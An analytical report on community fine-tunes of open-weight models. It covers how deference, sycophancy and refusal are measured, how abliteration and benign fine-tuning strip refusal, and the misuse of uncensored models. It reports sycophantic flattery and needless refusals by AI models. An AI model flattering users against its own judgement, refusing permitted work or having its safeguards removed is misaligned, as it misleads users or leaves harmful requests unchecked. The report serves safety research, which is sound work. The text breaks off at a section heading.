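# What community fine-tunes of open models show about how easily deference can be changed

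## What are community fine-tunes, and what counts as deference?

A community fine-tune is a version of an open-weight language model that people outside the developer have altered and published. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's trained parameters. Some people do this to get fewer refusals, some to get better fiction or a harsher critic, and many just want a model that sorts support tickets. Researchers can put the same questions to a fine-tune and its parent, the chat model the developer released, and compare the answers. This report looks at differences in deference, which is a model's tendency to give way to someone else's rules, opinions or instructions. The term describes a pattern in the output and doesn't imply that the model feels respect or fear.

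### How a chat assistant comes to refuse

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer adjusts these numbers over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. The result is a base model, which mostly continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both occur on web pages.

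Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it on sample conversations that show the desired behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. Preference training usually follows. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic method, in which crowd workers compare pairs of replies and the developer trains a second model to predict which reply they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward replies that this preference model scores highly. Newer methods replace some of the human judgements with AI ones, or train the assistant directly on the comparisons. The result is a trained character, a stable set of dispositions that includes when to refuse.

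Preference training also rewards agreeing with people. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then checked which features predicted the reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

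Post-training seems to explain only part of a model's tendency to agree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from five model lineages. Every base model already leaned toward a claim placed in the prompt, and leaned further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects came mainly from post-training. Base models mostly kept their answer when asked only "are you sure?", and every post-trained checkpoint gave answers up more often than its base did. The models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and were tested on multiple-choice questions. If the pattern holds more widely, a fine-tune that weakens the effects of post-training could stop a model from giving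 in to objections but leave it just as ready to follow a professor.

### What people do with published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, close abusive accounts and quickly replace the model. None of these controls apply to weights that someone has downloaded, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The only safeguard it still has is the model's trained character, which the downloader can change.

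Fine-tuning continues training a model's weights on a new, much smaller dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that modifies their effect, so the training can run on modest hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a laptop; a quantized copy is effectively the same model. Some people also edit the weights directly. The best-known example is abliteration, the community's name for suppressing an internal direction linked to refusal.

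The altered models fall into four groups by purpose. Uncensored models are deliberately changed to refuse less. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 originals on the sharing site Hugging Face. Roleplay fine-tunes are trained on fiction and character dialogue to play assigned characters well. Contrarian fine-tunes are trained to be less positive, to criticise or to argue back. Ordinary task fine-tunes are made for work such as medical coding, customer service or SQL, without deference in mind.

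That last group is needed as a control. Comparing a parent model with its published variants is a natural experiment, meaning that no researcher assigned the treatment. Training on ordinary data that contains nothing harmful (benign fine-tuning) can itself change a model's behaviour. If a model tuned on invoices also starts refusing less, then a drop in refusals in another variant is poor evidence that its maker's special data caused it.

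### Whom the model gives way to

An assistant takes instructions from several parties, who sometimes want different things. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the business customer who builds an application on the model, then those from the end user, and finally defaults that context alone can override. (OpenAI calls the business customer the "developer", a word that elsewhere in this field usually means the model's maker.) OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two examples. The safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be roasted overrides the default against abuse.

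Refusal is deference to the developer, since the model follows the developer's rules instead of doing what the user asked. Agreement is deference to the user's stated views or self-image. It becomes sycophancy when it overrides the model's own assessment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that a reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error, and that warmth alone doesn't make it sycophantic. Obedience is deference to whoever gives the instructions, either the user or the operator who writes the system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that often assigns the model a role.

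One objection to calling refusal "deference to the developer" is that models rarely describe it that way. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,200 replies from 16 models to harmful requests. Of the refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason and only 6% pointed to a policy. Post-training shaped both the refusals and their wording, so the stated reasons cannot show whether a model refuses out of conscience or deference. Here the label means only that the rule came from the developer. The rule could be a policy that can be removed on its own or part of something broader, and this affects what else we should expect to change when somebody removes refusal.

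When a user asks for something the developer has forbidden, the parent model can follow either the developer's rule or the user's request, and it refuses when it follows the rule. Removing refusal leaves only the user's request to follow. An uncensored model may therefore be more deferential to its user than its parent was, although its makers often advertise it as free or independent. The definitions don't imply that a model that refuses less will also agree more. It could answer every request and still tell its user that the sums are wrong.

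### One bad business plan

Suppose a user plans to buy umbrellas at $12, sell them at $9 and make up the difference by selling more of them. Each sale loses $3, so selling more increases the loss. No safety rule applies to this plan, so any model that refused to help with it would be malfunctioning.

A user who writes "I've worked on this for a year and I know it's brilliant, what do you think?" is asking for an opinion but hoping for praise. A model that replies "brilliant" is high on agreement. If the user instead writes "Write me a hundred words of pure praise for this plan, I'm reading it out at my leaving party," a model that writes the praise is being obedient, and most people would not call it sycophantic. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable assistant behaviour, instructs its judge not to count flattery that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI similarly treats its rule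 against sycophancy as a default that users can switch off by saying so.

The two requests show how agreement and obedience can combine. A parent model can decline a long list of topics and still call the umbrella plan brilliant. Its uncensored variant can discuss any topic and begin its reply by pointing out the missing $3. A contrarian fine-tune, told to write the party speech, might write a critique instead, showing both low agreement and low obedience, and the user may find this as irritating as a refusal. Roleplay models are the hardest case. A model told to play a ruthless investor will criticize the plan harshly because it is obeying, so a reply like "This will lose money" doesn't by itself show whether a model is resisting its user or following his instructions.

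Flattery, one form of deference, has appeared in a widely used model. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after users posted examples of its praise. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* that the model had called a joke business idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it.

### What the measures capture, and what they miss

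The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The simplest way to measure it is to search replies for stock phrases. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) searched for "i cannot", "as an ai", "my purpose" and several others. On medical exam questions, which no safety rule forbids, this search flagged 633 replies from an unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A fine-tune that changes the model's phrasing will shift such a count even if the model helps with exactly the same requests. Li and colleagues instead coded each reply by what it provided, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway. The refusal rate also depends on which requests are tested. In Li and colleagues' data, the models withheld what the user wanted for 95% of requests about violent crime and 47% of requests for specialised advice.

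A refusal rate also counts good and silly refusals alike. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama 2 model that declined to explain how to kill a Python process (a running program) because it could not help harm living beings. We therefore need a separate figure, harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers with the help the user wanted. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and producing unsafe replies to toxic ones (r = −0.032). With only 21 models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from roughly −0.46 to +0.41, so the two may still be related, but a high refusal rate is clearly little guarantee of safe replies. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

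Harmful compliance is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as help. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade every reply. The graders agreed almost perfectly about needless refusals (r = 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (r = 0.356), mostly because of partial answers and answers with disclaimers. One Llama model scored 0.11% with one grader and 1.12% with the other. Small differences between a parent model and a variant can therefore be meaningful only if the same grader scored both. A grader that scores willingness will also give full marks to a confident but nonsensical answer.

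Sycophancy is harder to measure than either. The test prompts must be ones where agreeing with the user differs from using good judgement, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't evidence of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used two designs that many later tests copy. In one, the assistant comments on an argument or poem that the user says they did or did not write. The text is the same in both cases, so the assistant's assessment should not change. In the other, the user responds to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the researchers count how often the assistant changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

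That count mixes two things: how hard the user's remark pushes, and how firmly the model held its answer. Yao and colleagues separate them. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities before anyone makes a suggestion and p its probabilities afterwards. Then

gap before = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

gap after = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before − gap after

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap it started with. Suppose one model gives its own answer 80% and the suggested one 10%, a log-probability gap of about 2.1. A second model gives them 60% and 30%, a gap of about 0.7. A push of 1.9 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, even though the remark influenced both equally. A fine-tune that only made a model less certain would therefore look more sycophantic on the usual count of switched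 answers.

The wording of an objection can greatly change how much deference a test measures. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited a benchmark in which only some objections name a rival answer. When an objection named one, small open models followed the user more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Some reversals are also justified, and when *FIGS* (2026) examined 25 that another benchmark's method had registered, 14 turned out to be correct updates. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models with a user and an outside source backing different wrong answers, and the models sided with the outside source more often. Part of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever is in the prompt.

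Flattery is separate from the deference on facts described above. Syco-bench has separate tests for whether a model takes the user's side in a quarrel, mirrors the user's position, favours ideas because they are the user's, and plays along with delusions. Scores on the four tests correlate only weakly across models. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can also praise its user lavishly without changing its judgement. A single "sycophancy rate" for a fine-tune therefore depends heavily on which test produced it.

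Behavioural tests cannot show whether a model that defers still holds its own assessment internally. To find out, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from the model's internal activations. Results so far are mixed. Gupta and colleagues cite work that found the correct answer was still present inside the model until a late stage overrode it. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which the correct answer became harder to read from the inner layers as the source became more authoritative.

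The usual test of obedience gives the model instructions that a short program can verify, such as a word limit or a required format, and counts how many it follows. This test is easy to run and objective, but it mostly measures competence. A model can fail by miscounting words, which isn't defiance. If it writes exactly 200 words, that doesn't show whether it would stay in an unpleasant role for an hour, or whether it would follow the system prompt or the user if the two disagreed.

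Instructions are more telling when they take a false belief for granted. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far the belief a reply expresses moves with the belief the user expresses; a score of 20 means it moves about a fifth as far. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about zero in conversation but 19 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, and all 18 models in the study also scored higher on such tasks. In the umbrella case, such a model would point out the $3 loss if the user asked its opinion, but would say less about it if he asked for a letter to the bank. The exact scores are somewhat uncertain, because conversational scores ran 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one model than on those written by the other, though the ranking of the models tested barely changed.

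## What has been made, and how far can it serve as an experiment?

Most counts of community fine-tunes cover only uncensored models, because the people counting are mainly worried about misuse. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. The search returned 17,727 repositories (published entries, each usually containing a single model's files). GPT-5 rejected 30% as false hits and sorted the rest into 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful datasets.

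Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. A keyword search also misses uncensored models whose makers describe them in other terms, as well as models that have already been deleted. The true number of originals could be well above or below 3,471.

The growth figures are more reliable than the total. From January 2024 to October 2025, makers published about 89 originals a month. In November 2025 a free tool automated abliteration, which had previously required some knowledge of how these models work internally. Over the next four and a half months, makers published an average of about 338 originals a month. People used the tool to make 132 originals in its first month, more than half of that month's output. Deletions may have lowered the counts for the early months, but they can't explain such a sudden increase.

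10a Labs identified 1,055 makers of uncensored models. Of these, 61% had published only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Copying is even more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for about half of the compressed copies. One of those three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but other people's copies of the same models remain.

### Why other counts differ

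Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models, more than three times as many, before the automated tool existed. They started with 1,218 models already known to be uncensored, then mapped how 17,104 models descended from one another and which datasets each had used. They used software to infer the rest by association, since a model tuned from an uncensored parent on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored too. They tested 84 of the results at random and all were uncensored, though the false-positive rate could still be up to about 3.5%.

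Much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including compressed copies and models that never had safeguards. Their most popular example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model that its developer released without safeguards, and it has over 19 million downloads. 10a Labs counted an original only if someone had deliberately altered its safety behaviour.

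Journalists tend to count listings or tags. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported more than 6,500 for July, using a slightly wider set of tags. Uploaders choose their own tags, and a tag count can mix original variants with copies of them. Comparisons between variants and their parent models should count only the originals, because a compressed copy adds no new case.

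### Refusal removal as a business

In September 2026 a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with many of its safeguards removed. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the startup advertises the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, and says the model still won't write child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder says the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. The startup released a cheaper version in October, the same week that researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version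 of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*, called this the worst possible time.

Other sellers range from the respectable to the openly criminal. Venice.ai, which also resells mainstream models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known community maker. The security company Sophos found a subscription to an uncensored AI for sale on a hacking forum (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*).

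Services that sell access to modified models make poor natural experiments unless the seller publishes the weights. Venice.ai's commissioned model is public, but Abliteration does not publish its modified weights, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the remaining refusals in Abliteration's service come from the weights, a hidden system prompt or a filter in front of the model.

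Hugging Face lets outsiders inspect weights, but it is unclear which models it will keep hosting. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that never refuses could help with all three even if nobody designed it to. In early October the company took down a GLM-5.3 variant whose name advertised offensive cyberattacks. It left up others with similar marketing and, Stokel-Walker writes, did not answer questions about why it treated them differently. Makers who want their models to stay online now have a reason to describe them vaguely, which would make those descriptions less useful to researchers.

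### Why people make them, and what others do with them

Eric Hartford, one of the first well-known makers of these fine-tunes, gave his reasons in *Uncensored Models* (2023). The open chat models he was modifying had been trained on ChatGPT's replies and, in his view, reflected OpenAI's choices. He described the models as generally aligned with American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive bias. He also objected to refusals that get in the way of legitimate work.

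His best-known argument is about ownership. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, comparing the model to his toaster, his car and his lighter. 404 Media quoted the passage in *Andreessen Horowitz funds uncensored AI*, its report on the venture capital firm's support for his work. Hartford also asked GPT-4 to rebut the essay and published the reply as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. In his introduction, he grants that both sides have some validity but calls his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

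Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that automated abliteration, is more concerned with power. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. He told Stokel-Walker that his tool produces "an answering machine".

Both men are asking for obedience. A toaster that argued about breakfast would be a bad toaster.

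There is good evidence for the complaint about needless refusals, beyond the example of models that refuse to kill a Python process. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. Its staff first sent the attack data to commercial frontier models, but this did not work, according to *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that they then turned to GLM 5.2 because a commercial model had refused. GLM 5.2 is Z.ai's own release, not a community fine-tune, so the episode is a good argument for keeping a capable open-weight model on hand but a weaker one for removing its refusals.

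But there is also a fair amount of evidence of misuse. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications and 229 GitHub projects built on uncensored models, and 32 related listings on three underground forums. The forum listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. One web service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. In 10a Labs' larger sample of 1,643 GitHub applications, the classifier marked 411 as malicious by design and the rest as ambiguous. NPR reports individual cases, including a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing.

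People clearly build criminal tools on uncensored models, but how much crime the models add is unknown. The applications in the 10a Labs sample averaged about seven GitHub stars, a rough sign of public interest, so most have probably had few users. Nobody has confirmed the chat-room claim. But people run these models on their own machines, where no company can see what they ask, so a lack of documented cases isn't reassuring.

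Weidmann likens AI to a search engine, which criminals can also use. But a search engine doesn't praise their plans. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" and will praise a user's idea of making a bomb.

Removing refusal may have made these models more sycophantic, as Hunter's remark suggests. But the parent model would have refused to discuss the bomb, so nobody could have seen it praise the plan. It may be just as enthusiastic about a harmless bad plan, such as selling umbrellas at a loss. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the parent and the modified models about plans that none of them refuses to discuss.

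### Strengths and weaknesses of the experiment

The makers' indifference to research makes their models more useful as an experiment. Someone who removes a model's refusals has little reason to check how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects, so any change in that rate is probably a side effect. Researchers who build their own variants can fool themselves more easily, for example by adjusting the training until the effect they expected appears.

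Makers also remove refusals in different ways, which helps separate possible causes. *What does abliteration actually cost* describes an early Hartford model, fine-tuned on conversations from which the refusals had been filtered out, and the direct weight edits that followed in 2024. If both kinds of variant flatter users more than their parent does, the loss of refusal is a plausible cause, since the two methods have little else in common. If only the fine-tuned variants flatter more, the training data is a more likely cause.

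Researchers can also do the reverse and compare one method across many parent models. One account in the 10a Labs survey applied the same tool to 72 model families in 79 days.

Often, however, outsiders don't know exactly what a maker did. In the 10a Labs survey, 21% of originals came with no indication of the technique, and even a stated technique doesn't reveal the training data. Labels can also mislead. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a hobbyist's comparison of published variants of one Google model, found that one of the most popular was not an abliteration.

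Some uncensored models were built from models that did not refuse in the first place. Lin and colleagues describe one whose maker trained a base model on three datasets stripped of alignment content. Comparing it with the chat model from the base model's developer would capture the effect of all the developer's post-training, of which refusal is only one part.

The published models are also a biased sample, because makers tend to upload what worked. If ten people try to remove refusal and seven end up with a model that still refuses or writes gibberish, the public may see only the three successes. The published models would then make removing refusal look easier, and less damaging to other abilities, than it is. The parent models are skewed toward small ones too. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of all entries have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop. Results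 from these models may not carry over to much larger ones.

The number of variants can also overstate the amount of evidence. In the hobbyist's comparison, two differently named variants had identical weights down to the last bit, and another pair was almost identical. Statisticians correct for this kind of duplication with an effective sample size. If n variants fall into families of m close relatives, and ρ is the correlation between relatives' scores, then

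effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Forty variants in five families of eight, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family, provide about as much information as five and a half independent variants. A researcher who treats them as forty independent variants will report far more confidence than the data support.

Merges are harder to use as experiments. If someone averages an uncensored model with a roleplay fine-tune and the result agrees with users more than the parent model did, either of the two models or the averaging itself could be responsible. It's better to leave merges out unless the researcher can also test each component model.

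Researchers can avoid many of these problems by making the variants themselves. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test in which the AI security company Alice applied one tool to six parent models and gave the originals and modified versions the same 110 harmful prompts. Alice knew exactly what had changed, and the sample didn't depend on what strangers chose to upload. But the test covers only one tool, while published variants cover far more methods and purposes, and harmful prompts alone can't show whether a model has become more sycophantic. A finding is most convincing when it appears both in a designed test and among variants that people made for their own reasons.

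### What a clean comparison holds fixed

A difference between a parent and its variant means something only if the two tests match in everything else. In practice, that requires the following:

- **The right parent.** Developers often release several models with similar names. The comparison needs the exact release that the maker started from, and it is safer to check the weights than to trust the description.
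- **The same precision.** Compressed copies outnumber originals by more than two to one, so it's easy to test a compressed variant against an uncompressed parent. Compression can shift a model's answers slightly, and a slight shift may be all that the researcher is looking for.
- **The same format.** A chat model expects a prompt template, a fixed pattern of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. With the wrong template, a model may ramble or ignore instructions, and look disobedient when it is only confused. The system prompt, the randomness setting and the maximum reply length should match too. (Researchers caught both template and compression errors in a stock-market study of modified models.)
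- **The same questions and grader.** For agreement and obedience, the researcher should compare scores only on prompts that both models answer. Otherwise, the variant's score includes replies to requests that the parent refused.

The control for a fine-tuned variant, a benign fine-tune, should come from the same parent and have had a similar amount of training. Then

effect of the special data = (variant − parent) − (control − parent) = variant − control

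In a hypothetical example, a parent model refuses 60% of borderline requests, its uncensored variant refuses 10%, and a version fine-tuned on invoices refuses 45%. The uncensored variant's rate is 50 percentage points below the parent's, but training on invoices also lowers the rate by 15 points, which leaves 35 attributable to the uncensoring data. Subtracting the uncensored variant's rate from the invoice version's gives the same 35 points without using the parent's rate, but only because both versions descend from the same parent. For a directly edited model, the equivalent control is an edit of the same size that is unrelated to refusal.

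The number of prompts also matters. With 110 prompts per model and scores near 50%, chance can produce a difference of about 13 percentage points in either direction (at the usual 95% level). Alice's modified models went from mostly refusing to almost always complying, a much larger change than that, but side effects on agreement may be much smaller. Narrowing the margin to three points takes roughly 2,100 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models answer the same prompts and the researcher compares their replies pair by pair.

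## How little does it take to weaken refusal, and why?

People who set out to remove a model's refusals usually succeed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models on Hugging Face, includes a test of 20 uncensored models and five unmodified chat models. On average, the uncensored models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made no visible difference, and some uncensored models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as those with 70 billion.

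DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, drafted the test's 50 requests, and the survey's author edited them by hand. The author avoided well-known safety benchmarks because developers might have trained their models on them. All but three of the requests are direct requests for something unsafe. GPT-5 graded the replies. In a sample of 300, its judgments of whether the model had complied matched the author's 99.7% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B's matched only 68.3% of the time, so a different grader could have produced a very different overall result.

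Both averages count partial help as compliance and depend on which requests the author called unsafe. One request is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, included because of Chinese content rules. Unmodified models answered requests of this sort fairly often. One of the five, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained on R1's output, complied with 39% of all the requests, which raised the average. The other four average about 14%.

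Judging by their names, only four of the 20 uncensored models descend directly from one of the five unmodified models in the test, which limits its value as a natural experiment. At least half of the 20 come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so there are fewer than 20 independent cases. Neither problem could plausibly produce a gap of 61 percentage points. But they do weaken the finding about size, because differences in family, method and compression among the 20 models could easily hide a moderate effect of size.

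Removal was also uneven. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions went from almost nothing to more than 75%, while compliance with requests for biased or stereotyping text rose least. The author guesses that makers don't prioritize that category.

### Ordinary data can do it too

The makers of those 20 models wanted fewer refusals, but refusals can also fall unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed this by fine-tuning two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The researchers then sent the models 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% in a small Llama 2 model, and from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, a similar collection, had a slightly smaller effect.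 Deliberately harmful data had a much larger one, with ten examples raising the share in GPT-3.5 Turbo from 1.8% to 88.8%.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the benign experiment on a much larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version for 200 steps on 1,600 ordinary examples. Three of the five datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain instructions and answers, with Code-Alpaca covering programming. The other two each contain a single kind of task, school-level maths problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA.

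Cao and colleagues then gave every model 288 harmful requests and had a language model label the answers. When judging whether a model had complied, a second language model agreed with the first on 98.1% of answers, though no human checked the labels. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

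The table shows harmful compliance in the 120 versions that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each range covers all the runs on that type of data.

| Parent model | Parent | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
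| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 10.1–35.8% | 0.7–1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |

Instruction data raised harmful compliance in every run, while task data usually had little effect. Gemma's harmful compliance fell slightly after training on either task. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on maths problems. For the other 18 versions, Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of two of the models on instruction data, and harmful compliance reached 41% to 84%.

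In one example, the original Llama-3.1-8B refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on Alpaca, its answer opens with a numbered plan. After the same amount of training on maths problems instead, it refuses. Neither dataset contains anything suggesting that robbing banks is acceptable.

### How much of it is luck?

Two training runs on the same model and data can produce models that differ considerably in how often they comply with harmful requests. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Cao and colleagues ran everything with three seeds, and their three versions of Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8% of harmful requests. The gap between the highest and lowest seed was about 26 points in that case, but the median gap was 5 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts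 Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which reports on 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, also finds that the seed shifts measured safety, often substantially. The randomness setting used during testing shifts it too.

This is a problem for anyone studying published fine-tunes, because a maker normally uploads one run. If a model tuned on cookery questions refuses less than its parent, the cause may be the cookery data or an unlucky random seed, and nobody can tell which from a single upload. A difference of five or ten points between two published variants therefore means little without repeated runs.

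The amount of data is a poor guide to the damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used only 100 examples from Alpaca. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on them, harmful compliance rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left it at 2.4%, and 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8%. (Cao and colleagues put the same parent at 0.7%, since they used different requests and a different grader. Levels aren't comparable between the two studies, only changes within each.)

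General damage to the models can't explain most of the loss of refusal. Full training did lower the model's score on a general knowledge exam from 68.6% to 55.0%, and the same damage may have weakened its refusals. But a Qwen model in the same study lost fewer than five points on that exam, and its compliance with harmful requests still rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, found the same pattern in models that take spoken input. One of them lost 5.3 points on a reasoning test while its compliance with a set of harmful requests rose by 53.5 points.

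Published fine-tunes vary in how much safety they lose, and some lose none. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight published relatives of a one-billion-parameter Llama chat model with that model on five misuse benchmarks. The relatives' safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average. However, one of the eight is the base model, which never had the chat model's post-training and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven scored about 3.1 points lower on average, and one fine-tune was 6.2 points safer than its parent. A group of small Qwen fine-tunes showed no average loss.

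These losses look mild next to the laboratory results. But Han and Takahashi chose unusually well-documented models, whose makers may train more carefully. The study's combined score may also be a crude measure of refusal, since an abliterated model in the Llama group lost only 1.9 points on it. The published evidence therefore supports the modest claim that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusal a little and sometimes a lot.

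### What a direction in activation space is

To find out why refusal is so easy to lose, researchers study what happens inside the model between the request and the answer. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space, and we can measure how far along it any point lies.

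Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Suppose that harmless requests average (1, 1) and harmful requests average (4, 5). The arrow from the first average to the second is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8). To find a request's position along it, multiply each coordinate by the matching number and add:

position = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

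Along this direction, the harmless average is at 1.4 and the harmful average is at 6.4. A new request at the point (3, 2) has a position of 3.4, which is 40% of the way from harmless to harmful. A request at (7, −1) has the same position, although the two points are far apart. A position along one direction leaves out everything else about the point, so a model's activations can change a great deal without changing that position.

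*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that suppressing one direction in a chat model's activations stops it from refusing most harmful requests, and that adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. Abliteration is based on this finding.

Later work suggests that "a single direction" is too simple a description. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal. They also found cones of directions in which every direction controls refusal.

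*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Pairs of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. (In the toy example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the horizontal axis have a similarity of 0.6.) Yet strengthening any of the 11 made models refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more details.

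Suppression was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. An uncensored model might therefore answer any question about explosives but still say that it can't taste food.

### The request still registers as harmful

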